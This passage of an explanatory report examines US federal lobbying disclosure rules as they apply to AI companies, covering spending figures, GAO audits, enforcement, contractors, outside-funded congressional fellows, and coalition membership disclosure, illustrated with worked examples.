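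These errors may explain some conflicting figures in the press. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million. Anthropic's own report, listed by LegiList, a website that tracks lobbying filings, gives $840,000. Outside firms' fees could account for the difference, though there may be another reason. Amended reports can also lead to double counting. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and then filed a corrected report for $920,000, which someone could mistakenly add to the first. Counting only the corrected report for that quarter, Anthropic spent $3.13 million in 2025.

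Even correct totals may not be comparable between companies. The LDA lets companies and many nonprofits calculate their spending with definitions from tax law instead of its own. The tax definitions include lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public, which the LDA leaves out, but they cover fewer federal executive officials. Anthropic used the LDA's definitions. A rival that used the tax definitions and spent the same amount in Washington could report far more if it was also lobbying against a bill in California. The report shows which method a filer chose, but news stories that rank companies by spending rarely mention it.

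### How large AI lobbying is

Published estimates of AI lobbying count different things, including people, fees and whole corporate lobbying budgets.

Public Citizen's study counts 3,570 individual lobbyists, and someone who spent one afternoon on AI counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. The study's figure of 6,110 is the number of pairings of a lobbyist with a client. Tanglis and O'Grady sometimes describe these pairings as lobbyists whom clients "hired", so it is easy to mistake the figure for a number of people.

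The number of pairings has grown faster than the number of people. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of people rose from 1,332 to 3,570, and the number of pairings from 1,672 to 6,110, so the average AI lobbyist went from about 1.3 AI clients to 1.7. Much of the growth came from existing lobbyists taking on more clients, or from more of their clients becoming interested in AI. The number of clients also rose, from just over 300 to more than 1,000. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings in 2025, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and others for the rest.

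Tanglis and O'Grady calculated the share of federal lobbyists who worked on AI using a count of all federal lobbyists from OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics. OpenSecrets counted 13,699 in 2025. AI lobbyists made up 26 percent of them, up from 11 percent in 2022. Counts like these depend on how filers spell names, and ProPublica's page on the Center for AI Policy appears to list one lobbyist as both "Fitzella" and "Fitezella". Such errors are probably small compared with the growth since 2022.

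Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. These figures leave out what companies spent on their own lobbyists. Since firms don't divide their fees by subject, the figures also depend on whether an analyst counts the whole fee whenever a report mentions AI, which overstates the total, or divides it by some rule of thumb.

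The method also seems to vary between stories. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, cited a Bloomberg Government analysis that put AI lobbying revenue at more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record of $37.2 million set at the end of that year. The two figures can't belong to the same series, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that revenue jumped by over 40 percent in one quarter. Each analysis shows strong growth on its own terms, 38 percent in one and 36 percent in the other.

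Totals for individual companies are the easiest to find and the least specific to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that 11 top technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, a figure that covers everything they lobbied about. The $5.9 million that Gold reported for Meta in the third quarter of 2026 also covers all subjects. In the first quarter, Meta's subjects included data privacy, encryption, copyright and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

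For a company that does little besides AI, the total is a much closer measure of AI lobbying. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later and nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. It spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though still less than the largest technology companies.

### What the auditors check

The House and Senate offices that receive the filings can ask for corrections in writing but cannot enforce the law. If a lobbyist does not respond properly within 60 days, the offices refer the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, which can seek a civil fine of up to $200,000 per violation. Someone who breaks the law "knowingly and corruptly" can go to prison for up to five years.

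For GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest of its annual audits, auditors drew a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from the 71,497 filed between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. They left out reports with no lobbying activity or less than $5,000 in income or expenses, because there was little in them to check. They then interviewed the lobbyists or their representatives and asked for documents to support each part of their reports.

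GAO estimates that filers had documents to support the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports, all the issue codes in 87 percent, and the names of individual lobbyists in 80 percent. Filers could also document their contacts in 81 to 84 percent of the reports that listed the Senate, the House or federal agencies. The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points for most of these estimates and 14 for the one on federal agencies.

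The guidance recommends that lobbyists keep records for at least six years but doesn't require it, so a missing document doesn't prove that a report was wrong. Lobbyists corrected nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them.

Lobbyists' past government jobs were the weakest part of the disclosures. GAO estimates that 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed them. Auditors found these omissions by checking lobbyists' careers on firms' websites and in a commercial database, as well as using what the lobbyists gave them. This matters for AI lobbying because a former job with a committee or senator is often the best clue to whom a lobbyist can reach. Someone using the two Anthropic registrations to judge the firms' connections would be more likely to miss a connection than to see a false one.

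For most other fields, the audit tests whether lobbyists can support what they reported, but it cannot establish whether they reported everything. A firm that met Commerce officials about chip exports and left the department off its form would probably pass, unless its own papers or answers revealed the meeting. The audit has the same weakness on outside organizations that fund and direct the lobbying. Four lobbyists in the sample said they had worked with such organizations, and one of the four had not disclosed it. GAO had to take the word of the rest of the sample that they had worked with none, because it has no independent source to check against.

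### What happens to those who don't file

Enforcement consists mostly of reminders. By December 2025 the US Attorney's Office had received 12,391 referrals for missing reports from the filing years 2016 to 2025. The referrals covered quarterly reports and the reports that lobbyists and their employers file twice a year on political contributions. Filers had since submitted the missing reports in about 46 percent of these cases.

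Not all of the other 54 percent involve people hiding their lobbying. The office says it cannot locate the lobbyist in about 10 percent of referrals. Many others concern individual lobbyists who failed to file a contribution report and no longer work for the firm. The total counts missing reports, not people, so one person can account for several. The office suspends its efforts when someone who keeps missing deadlines no longer seems to be lobbying. It reserves closer investigation for "chronic offenders", who have more than 10 referrals and are allegedly still lobbying.

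The office has one full-time coordinator for this work, three part-time paralegals, and prosecutors it can call on. Its only full-time civil investigator retired in 2025, and it planned to fill the post in 2026. In 2025 it began sending automatic emails to lobbyists who missed a deadline, and officials say people answer these faster than letters or phone calls. Officials told GAO that they have enough staff and legal authority. They reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist under the LDA in 2025.

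That record is easier to defend for late paperwork than for deliberate concealment. A registered firm that forgets a report will usually file after a reminder, and taking it to court would achieve little. But all 12,391 referrals concerned missing reports, which the House and Senate offices notice because they already expect a report from that lobbyist or firm. The offices have no list of people who should have registered but never did.

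GAO's audits don't cover lobbyists who never register, and the law does not require them to. Suppose the former committee director who advises an AI developer spends 40 percent of her time lobbying for it, calls Senate staff every week and never registers. GAO cannot draw her name in its sample, and she will not get an automatic email. The US Attorney's Office would have to hear about her some other way, such as from a reporter, a rival or a colleague.

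## Contractors, staffing agencies, subcontractors and funded fellows

AI companies and their critics pay many people for policy work without putting them on the payroll. When one of them lobbies the federal government, the law's definition of an employee determines who must report the lobbying, and therefore where to look for the person's name.

### Employees and independent contractors

The U.S. Code defines an employee as any "officer, employee, partner, director, or proprietor" of an organization, excluding independent contractors and uncompensated volunteers. The definition is partly circular, since it includes the word "employee", and it gives no test for telling an employee from a contractor. Tax and labor law have such tests, which depend largely on how much control the payer has over the work, but the definition doesn't refer to them.

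Contractors can still be lobbyists. The law covers people a client has "employed or retained" for pay, so a contractor who makes two lobbying contacts and meets the 20 percent test qualifies just as a salaried employee would. But an organization registers only on behalf of its own employees who are lobbyists, so a contractor has to register herself, or the firm that employs her does.

The word "director" covers some people who probably don't think of themselves as employees. Suppose a paid board member of an AI developer works 30 hours for it in a quarter and spends six of those hours, or 20 percent, preparing for and making two visits to senators. On a plain reading he is a lobbyist, and if the developer is registered it must list him. The full-time chief executive could make the same visits without coming near 20 percent.

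### The self-employed contractor

The LDA treats a self-employed lobbyist as a lobbying firm with one member. She registers in her own name, lists herself as the lobbyist, names the client, and reports each quarter what the client paid her for lobbying. Anyone who searches the filings for the client's name should find her.

A client's own lobbying report won't name its contract lobbyists, because guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House tells registrants to leave out contract lobbyists they don't employ. A registered client must still include what it pays them for lobbying activities in its quarterly total, whether or not they have to register. Those who do register are named on a separate form.

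Hiring a contractor can make lobbying more visible. A small nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules might pay one person $8,000 a quarter to lobby Congress and have no other lobbying expenses. If she is its employee, the nonprofit is under the $16,000 threshold for organizations with their own lobbyists, and nobody has to file anything. If she is self-employed, the $3,500 threshold for lobbying firms applies, so she must register and name the nonprofit as her client.

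The result is different if she never contacts an official. Then she isn't a lobbyist and files nothing. If the nonprofit has no lobbyists among its own employees, it files nothing either, however much it pays her. It could spend $200,000 a year on contractors who write amendments for other groups' lobbyists to take to Congress, and no federal lobbying report would have to mention it. The same would be true if those writers were on its staff, because the gap comes from the rule that a lobbyist must make contacts. Hiring them as contractors does little to widen the gap.

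### TechNet's advertisement

In early 2025 TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, advertised for an "AI Policy and Communications Contractor" at $10,000 to $15,000 a month to support the team that lobbies state governments. TechNet said this team had eight regional executive directors, one deputy, and contract lobbyists in many of the more important states. It also said that in 2024 the team worked on 775 bills in 45 states, Puerto Rico and Washington, DC, and that TechNet's position prevailed 87 percent of the time.

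The contractor's main job was to follow AI bills daily and mark up their text with the changes TechNet wanted. The contractor would first have to get member companies to agree on a position, with the executive directors' help. The contractor would also compare the major AI bills in charts, report on the positions of key legislators, and prepare "AI 101" slide decks for lawmakers. In meetings with legislators, the contractor would be a "behind-the-scenes resource" for the executive directors. TechNet expected the work to last through August 2025, by which time most state legislatures have finished their regular sessions.

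The contractor is not a lobbyist under the federal test because state legislators are not covered officials, so colleagues' meetings with them are not lobbying contacts. The pay is well above any threshold, and the LDA would count redlining a bill for those meetings as preparation if the officials were federal. Whether a state would require registration depends on that state's law.

If TechNet had advertised the same job for bills in Congress, the contractor would earn $30,000 to $45,000 over three months, and lobbying activities would probably take up far more than 20 percent of the contractor's time. Whether the rules covered the contractor would then depend on lobbying contacts. A contractor who sits beside TechNet's lobbyist and passes her notes has probably not communicated with the Senate aide they are meeting. If the contractor answers the aide's question about a clause, and does something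 similar at another meeting, that could be two lobbying contacts. Emailing an aide a slide deck to win support for TechNet's position is also a contact, but if TechNet's lobbyist sends the deck, the contact is hers.

A contractor who crossed that line would have to register as a one-person firm with TechNet as the client, but one who contributed the same expertise to the meeting and stayed silent would not. "Behind-the-scenes" fits the silent role, although TechNet may have chosen the phrase for a different reason. In the advertisement, TechNet stresses that the contractor must preserve the executive directors' "authority and autonomy", which suggests a concern about who speaks for TechNet in each state.

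Some of the contractor's pay might appear in a federal report even though the work concerned the states. A registered association that calculates its expenses with the tax-law definitions, which include state lobbying, would add the cost of redlining a Colorado bill, for example, to its federal total. Readers would see a larger total but could not tell from the report that it included a contractor's pay or work on an AI bill.

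It's also unclear how independent such a contractor would be. According to the advertisement, the contractor would report to a senior vice president, work closely with the regional directors, and take on more or less work as TechNet needs it. Many employees have a similar arrangement. If a contractor like this made lobbying contacts in Washington, the LDA's definition wouldn't settle who had to disclose them. TechNet could argue that she should register herself, and someone else could argue that she was an employee whom TechNet should have listed.

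### The subcontracted firm

Lobbying firms also hire each other. In one example in the guidance, a client, P, already has a general lobbying firm, F, and becomes interested in a new subject. F knows of a smaller firm, L, with a good record in that area, and hires and pays L with P's agreement.

L then has 45 days to register. On the form, it names its client as "F on behalf of P" and lists P again as an affiliated organization. If P were an AI developer and L a specialist in export controls, L's filing would show who was paying L and whose interests it was serving. This is one of the better results in the guidance, because the law could easily have let L name only the firm that paid it.

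The same approach should work when the intermediary is not a lobbying firm. Under the guidance, a registrant that is part of a larger effort generally names whoever pays it as the client "on behalf of" the third party. If an AI company hires a communications agency to run a campaign, and the agency brings in a lobbyist for a few weeks, her form should name both the agency and the AI company. If she named only the agency, the House and Senate offices would have little reason to suspect an omission.

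Subcontracting makes the money harder to follow. Say the AI developer pays F $90,000 in a quarter, and F passes $30,000 of it to L. L reports $30,000 in income. F probably reports the full $90,000, because a lobbying firm must report its gross income from a client, including costs it passes on. If the developer has its own lobbyists, its report also includes the $90,000. Adding these three amounts gives $210,000, although the developer paid only $90,000. An alphabetical list of clients would also put L's work under F's name, and anyone counting clients might mistake "F on behalf of P" for a client separate from P.

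All of this depends on L having a lobbyist and earning more than $3,500 in the quarter. If F pays L only for research and draft language, L doesn't register, and F has no duty to mention it. F still names the developer in its own report.

### The worker from a staffing agency

A company can also use a staffing agency, which employs the worker, pays her wages and bills the company for her time. The company decides what she does each day. The guidance has no example of this arrangement in its sections on registration and quarterly reporting, and there are at least two ways to read how the statute applies to it.

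On one reading, the agency is a lobbying firm, which the law defines as a person or entity with at least one employee who is a lobbyist for a client other than itself. The agency employs the worker and she lobbies for the company, so the agency must register and name the company as its client. The definition doesn't depend on what else a business does, so it can cover an agency that mostly supplies software testers and office staff.

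On the other reading, the company is the real employer, because it chooses her tasks, sends her to meetings and can end the arrangement. It should then list her among its own lobbyists.

The closest official support for this second reading is the guidance on corporate groups. Under its basic rule, if a lobbyist works for a subsidiary and her lobbying also helps the parent company, the subsidiary registers as the formal employer. But where several subsidiaries each have a small share of a lobbyist's time and little control over the work, the parent that "in fact exercises actual control" can count as the employer and file a single registration. It must disclose that the lobbyists are employees of the subsidiaries and identify the subsidiaries as affiliated organizations. The guidance justifies this exception on the grounds that the LDA does not specifically define "employee" and that the Act's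 policy is to reveal the "real parties in interest".

The analogy is imperfect because a parent owns its subsidiaries, while an AI company and its staffing agency are usually separate businesses. The exception also allows the parent to file but doesn't require it to. The agency reading therefore seems closer to the text, though the law's purpose gives the control reading some support. To be safe, a company could ask the agency to register, or list the worker on its own form and explain the arrangement there.

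A made-up example shows that the choice can matter. An agency places a policy specialist with a small AI developer for 520 hours over 13 weeks. It bills the developer $100 an hour and pays her $65. She spends 130 hours on lobbying activities, including several meetings with Senate staff, and the rest on compliance. Lobbying takes up 25 percent of her time for the developer, so she is a lobbyist. The developer has no other lobbying expenses.

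The developer has paid $13,000 for her lobbying, and there are two reasonable readings of the facts. If the agency is a lobbying firm, that income exceeds the $3,500 limit, and the agency must register, name the developer and list her. If the developer is her employer, the limit is $16,000, and nobody has to register unless her desk and travel, which would count toward the developer's expenses, come to more than $3,000.

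The money limits don't matter for a large developer that is already registered. It must include the $13,000 in its total on either reading, and the only doubt is whether its report or the agency's should name her. The risk is that neither will, because the agency might assume that the developer will report her, since it runs her work, while the developer might leave her off as a contract lobbyist whom it doesn't employ. Each would have a plausible excuse, and GAO's audit would be unlikely to catch the omission because it samples only filed reports.

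The guidance has one example about temporary workers, though it concerns what they say to officials. A company hires recent college graduates to survey congressional staff by reading out prepared questions and recording the answers. Because the graduates ask only for information, their conversations are not lobbying contacts. An AI company could use the same method to learn which Senate offices are undecided about overriding state AI laws. The cost might still count as a lobbying expense if the company planned to use the answers in its own lobbying, but the graduates would not be lobbyists. That would change if they also asked the aides to support a bill.

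### Fellows on outside salaries

Nonprofits also recruit specialists, pay their salaries and help them find temporary posts, usually for a year or two, in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Offices with little money for technical staff get an expert for free. Two of these programs drew attention in late 2023, when Congress was starting to write AI bills.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service began in 2022 as a project of Open Philanthropy, a funder whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Horizon was paying more than a dozen fellows. Three senators who led work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or the related subject of biosecurity. A fellow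 in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI, at a time when Blumenthal was proposing licenses for advanced AI.

Some researchers feared that Open Philanthropy's fellows would draw Congress away from present harms such as biased systems, because the funder is particularly concerned with catastrophic risks from future AI. Critics also objected to financial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said, "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from."

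Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the program does not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. It also said rules on the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals, so its support for such rules was not a favor to those companies. Moskovitz said he would put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy.

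The reporters did find a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy described suitable applicants as people who shared its concern with global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later description of the program omitted this language. A funder could prefer applicants with similar concerns early on and still leave fellows alone once they start work, so the document weakens the claim about screening more than the claim about control.

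Zwetsloot described the placement process in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host agree to a match, Horizon pays the fellow. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000. The host and the fellow decide what the fellow works on. Horizon's fundraising policy rules out money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes.

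AI companies helped fund the second program. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has sent scientists to work in government for about 50 years, added six AI fellows in the fall of 2023. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had together provided about 35 percent of the funding. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon. The fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of five senators, including Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

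The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July 2023, then wrote to friends who ran technology companies. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI agreed that he had not acted for it. AAAS said the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where fellows worked. But the companies knew when they gave the money that it would put AI specialists in Congress while Congress was deciding how to regulate the companies.

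Some sponsorship was more open. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had technology fellows in two House offices and described their posts as "presented by" Google and Facebook, so anyone who read the listing could see which company was paying. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected strongly to the corporate branding, telling Bordelon that it was probably not illegal but almost certainly unethical.

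### How the lobbying rules apply to fellows

The LDA treats a fellow in Congress as an official who can be lobbied rather than as a lobbyist. Its list of covered officials includes anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" of a member or committee, and a fellow who drafts bills for a senator fits that description even though someone else pays the salary. If an OpenAI lobbyist twice urges that fellow to change an AI bill, those are two lobbying contacts.

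A lobbying contact must be made on behalf of a client, and a fellow who advises a senator under instructions from the senator's staff is working for the senator. Neither Horizon nor AAAS has hired the fellow to lobby for it, so the fellowship does not require either to register. For the same reason, a company's gift toward the salaries is probably not a lobbying expense. This conclusion would be less certain if a funder told a fellow which provisions to push for. The organizations' statements about who controls the fellows therefore matter legally as well as ethically, but outsiders have little to check them against.

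In the executive branch, the phrase about people who function as employees applies only to the Executive Office of the President, so a fellow at the White House is normally a covered official, while one in the Commerce Department normally isn't.

The difference lasts after the fellowship ends, because lobbying filings list only past jobs that were covered posts. If the Senate fellow later lobbies for an AI company, the filing by the company or its lobbying firm should show the Senate job, while the Commerce Department fellow would have nothing to list.

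AI companies can also have staff working alongside officials under a government contract. Communications that a federal contract requires are not lobbying contacts, and the guidance gives the example of a contractor's staff who provide technical assistance to an agency. Engineers who help a department run an AI model can explain to its secretary how the model works without making a lobbying contact. The exception doesn't cover attempts to influence policy or win a new contract, so a conversation that begins as technical support can become lobbying if the engineers try to influence next year's budget.

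Politico cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Congress has its own ethics rules for staff and fellows. The public learns about particular fellows mostly from the programs themselves. Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, and AAAS told Bordelon who its corporate donors were.

That information may not identify the original donor. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations. It has also received millions from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages accounts through which wealthy people give to charities, so knowing that the foundation made a grant does not necessarily reveal whose money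 it was.

### Where the fellowships stand now

The Washington Examiner reported that by late 2025 Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and at the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the White House. Some had worked on export controls. Horizon mentioned "supporting export controls" in its profile of a fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another fellow had studied the controls at the Commerce bureau that administers them.

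The Examiner also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The timing alone is weak evidence of the fellow's influence, since many Republicans worried about China support such controls without a fellow's help. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that host organizations direct the fellows' work entirely. The Examiner also noted that some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

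Whether fellows stay in government is disputed. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Bordelon that fellows typically leave Congress within a year or two, so offices never build up lasting expertise. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the program by then had stayed in policy or public service. Both may be right, because a fellow who leaves Congress for a think tank still works in policy. Supporters regard permanent government jobs for fellows as the purpose of the program, but critics object that such jobs can let a donor's influence outlast the grant.

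Horizon is still growing. Its latest call for applications, which Rutgers advertised, was for full-time posts starting in 2027 and closed on August 30, 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a new senior level, typically for people with at least 12 years' experience, who may lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks.

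AAAS has also continued its AI fellowships. Wood (2025) reported that it chose six fellows from more than 230 candidates for posts in Congress from September 2025 to August 2026. The 35 percent share from AI companies describes the first group, in 2023, and may not hold for later ones.

A third program, TechCongress, began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but had stopped taking corporate donations by 2023. Its founder, Travis Moore, is a former congressional aide who was deeply uncomfortable when he had to ask a large technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill. He argues that fellows who know the technology help Congress resist the industry. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows who joined House and Senate offices in 2026, with subjects including AI and export controls.

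Congress still has few AI specialists of its own. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, and that Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to hire the first. Moran calls the post a fellowship, but he is recruiting for it himself, for his personal staff.

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would require more disclosure about people who work for federal agencies without being government employees. Senator Young introduced the bill in February 2026 with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. Its definition of a "temporary fellow" includes contractors and consultants as well as fellows. Before doing AI work for an agency under the act, each would have to sign a certificate, along with the agency head, promising not to perform functions that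 only the government should perform. Every year the agency's inspector general would report how many such people the agency used, what they did and who paid them.

Those reports would go to four congressional committees and the White House budget office, and the bill does not require anyone to publish them. The bill also covers only agencies, so it would not have applied to the Horizon fellow who worked in Young's own office in 2023.

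## Coalitions and trade associations under US federal law

When organizations lobby through a group, the lobbyists register in the usual way, and the filing lists their names and the group's. Separate rules determine whether it also lists the group's members.

Lobbying disclosure forms do not, by default, name the members of a coalition or association. Under the LDA, the client is "the coalition or association and not its individual members", a rule that the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House quote in their guidance. A firm that lobbies for TechNet or Chamber of Progress, both technology industry groups, therefore names the group as its client.

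A coalition can be a client without being a legal entity or having a name. If it has no name, the lobbying firm makes one up for the registration and adds "(Informal Coalition)" or a similar label. Five chip companies that informally agree to share a lobbyist could appear in the public record as "Chip Export Group (Informal Coalition)".

These rules cover only federal lobbying. Groups that work on state bills or ballot measures, such as the child safety coalition that OpenAI backed in California, are subject to state law, and California has its own rules for coalitions.

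### When the form must name a member

A registrant must name any member that counts as an affiliated organization. Under the U.S. Code, a member counts if it both gives the coalition or its lobbying firm more than $5,000 in the quarter to fund the lobbying and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying. The registrant lists the member's name, address and principal place of business on the LD-1, or on a later LD-2 if the member qualifies after registration. Neither form has a field for how much a US member paid.

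Only money for lobbying counts toward the $5,000 threshold. If a company pays an association $100,000 a quarter in dues and the association spends 4 percent of its dues on lobbying, the company has contributed $4,000 to lobbying and falls below the threshold.

The timing of payments can also matter. In one of the guidance's examples, each of an association's 20 members pays $20,000 a year toward lobbying, and the association has to list a member with a seat on its board. If payments were spread evenly over the year, each member would pay exactly $5,000 a quarter, which does not exceed the $5,000 threshold. The example makes sense only if members pay in one or two installments. An association that bills quarterly might reach a different answer for the same annual sum.

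The guidance's examples of active participation include choosing or hiring the lobbyists, setting priorities among bills, designing the strategy, taking a leading role in forming an ad hoc coalition, and sitting on a committee responsible for lobbying decisions. A member is passive if it only pays dues, receives reports on legislation, attends a general meeting or occasionally answers a lobbyist's request for technical help. It also remains passive if it states its position on a bill openly and on the same terms as every other member, for instance in a questionnaire. An occasional informal remark about strategy doesn't make a member active if the member has no authority to direct the lobbying.

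TechNet advertised for an AI policy contractor who had to get member companies to agree on positions. In that kind of work, the line between passive and active members can be fine. A company that gives its view on a bill when TechNet asks all its members is passive, while one whose vice president decides which bills TechNet will fight is active. Outsiders see the same TechNet position in both cases.

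Board seats are harder to classify because their effect depends on the association. In the guidance's example with 20 members, lobbying is a substantial part of the association's mission, and a board seat is enough to make a member active. In another example, an association of 1,000 members does only a modest amount of lobbying. Its board approves an overall lobbying budget and leaves the rest to a separate committee, so a board seat alone does not make a member active.

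### Sums from the guidance

In the guidance's simplest example, ten organizations form a coalition and each contributes $50,000. One member's vice president for government relations belongs to the informal group that directs the strategy. The coalition's lobbyists must disclose that member because it has given ten times the $5,000 threshold and helps run the lobbying.

In another example, 1,000 members each pay an association $1,000 a month. An employee of one member sits on the group that plans and supervises the lobbying, which is clearly active participation. But the registrant doesn't have to list that member, because it pays only $3,000 a quarter. Every member pays the same amount, so the registrant need not name any of them, although together they pay $3 million a quarter.

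The guidance also describes an association whose 100 members each pay $30,000 a month for lobbying, or $90,000 a quarter. One member sends an employee to the annual conference, informally shares its list of legislative priorities, and helps when the lobbyists occasionally ask for information. Although this member pays 18 times the disclosure threshold, the association doesn't have to disclose it because the member's role is passive. A US member's payments alone never trigger disclosure.

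### The 2007 change and the website option

Before 2007, members could more easily stay off the form. A member counted as affiliated only if it gave more than $10,000 toward the lobbying in six months and planned, supervised or controlled the lobbying "in whole or in major part". The current threshold is equivalent, at $5,000 a quarter, but it also counts money given to the coalition rather than directly to its lobbyists. The larger change was to the second condition, which a member now meets if it "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling the lobbying.

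The guidance treats control of about 20 percent as a "major part". On that reading, ten companies with equal control of a coalition would not have appeared on the form, because each had only 10 percent. Supporters of the reform, including Senator Carl Levin, wanted it to cover what they called "stealth coalitions", groups with harmless-sounding names that lobbied without identifying the interests behind them. A trade association of manufacturers challenged the new rule in court and lost.

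Congress also softened the rule in the same reform by letting a registrant leave an affiliated organization off the form if the coalition's public website lists it as a member or contributor. The registrant must give the address of that web page on the form and update the registration if the page stops showing the information. This exception doesn't cover a member that plans, supervises or controls the lobbying in whole or in major part, so the old test now determines which members must appear on the form itself.

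The website option can reveal more members' names but less about their roles. A form that follows the ordinary rule lists only the members that both pay for the lobbying and help direct it. A website may, for example, list 80 members alphabetically without indicating which four run the campaign.

### A made-up AI coalition

Suppose three companies form Americans for Practical AI, which pays a lobbying firm $400,000 a quarter to persuade Congress to override state AI laws. The policy director of a large model developer, the founder of a startup, and the coalition's director set the strategy together.

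| Member | Pays per quarter | Role | On the LD-1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $360,000 (90 percent) | Sits on the strategy group | Yes, as an affiliated organization |
| Cloud provider | $36,000 | Attends general meetings and reads updates | No, because it is passive |
| Startup | $4,000 | Sits on the strategy group | No, because it pays too little |

The LD-1 lists the coalition as the client and the model developer as an affiliated organization. The firm's LD-2 reports $400,000 in income from the coalition, but a reader can't tell from the filings that the developer paid 90 percent of it. The startup has as much say over strategy as the developer, but the firm would have to list it only if it paid $1,001 more.

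The developer can't use the website option because, with one of three seats, it has about a third of the control. If the coalition expanded the group to ten companies with equal say, the developer's share would fall to a tenth, and the form could list a web address instead of its name. The exclusion depends on control, not money, although a firm would have trouble arguing that a member paying 90 percent of the bill had only a tenth of the influence.

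If the developer's billionaire founder paid the $360,000 himself and joined the strategy group as an individual, the form would name nobody behind the coalition. The LDA's affiliation test applies to organizations, and the law doesn't require any information about individuals who are members of, or donors to, the client. The same exception covers a wealthy critic of the AI industry who pays for and directs a campaign for stricter rules.

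### What the records of AI groups show

Franklin Square Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for the AI Integrators Council lists eight affiliated organizations: Alteryx, Atlassian, Box, DocuSign, Peraton, SAIC, Salesforce and Twilio. Most sell business software, while Peraton and SAIC are government contractors. A reader can infer from the affiliation rule that each pays more than $5,000 a quarter and helps direct the lobbying, so together they pay more than $40,000 a quarter. The form doesn't show whether one of them pays most of it. It gives the lobbying firm's suite as the council's address and "Issues related to AI policy" as the subject.

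The AI Supply Chain Alliance, which represents companies that build the physical equipment for AI, appears to use the website option. CO2EFFICIENT's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) gives a web address and no names in the section for affiliated organizations. The government's copy doesn't preserve the list of affiliated organizations, so someone who looks up the registration in five years will depend on what the website shows then. The registration labels the alliance an informal coalition, and this group too has the same street address as its lobbyists.

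Most public information about the AI Infrastructure Coalition comes from the group itself and from reporters. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) named 15 members, including the utilities Entergy, NextEra and PG&E and the data center operators Digital Realty and QTS, but didn't report what each one pays. The executive director is Brian O. Walsh, a longtime Republican campaign strategist. *When a big-time politician walks into a local zoning battle* (Plautz and Snider, 2025) reports that the lobbying firm Hogan Lovells also backs the coalition, although it isn't on Axios' list.

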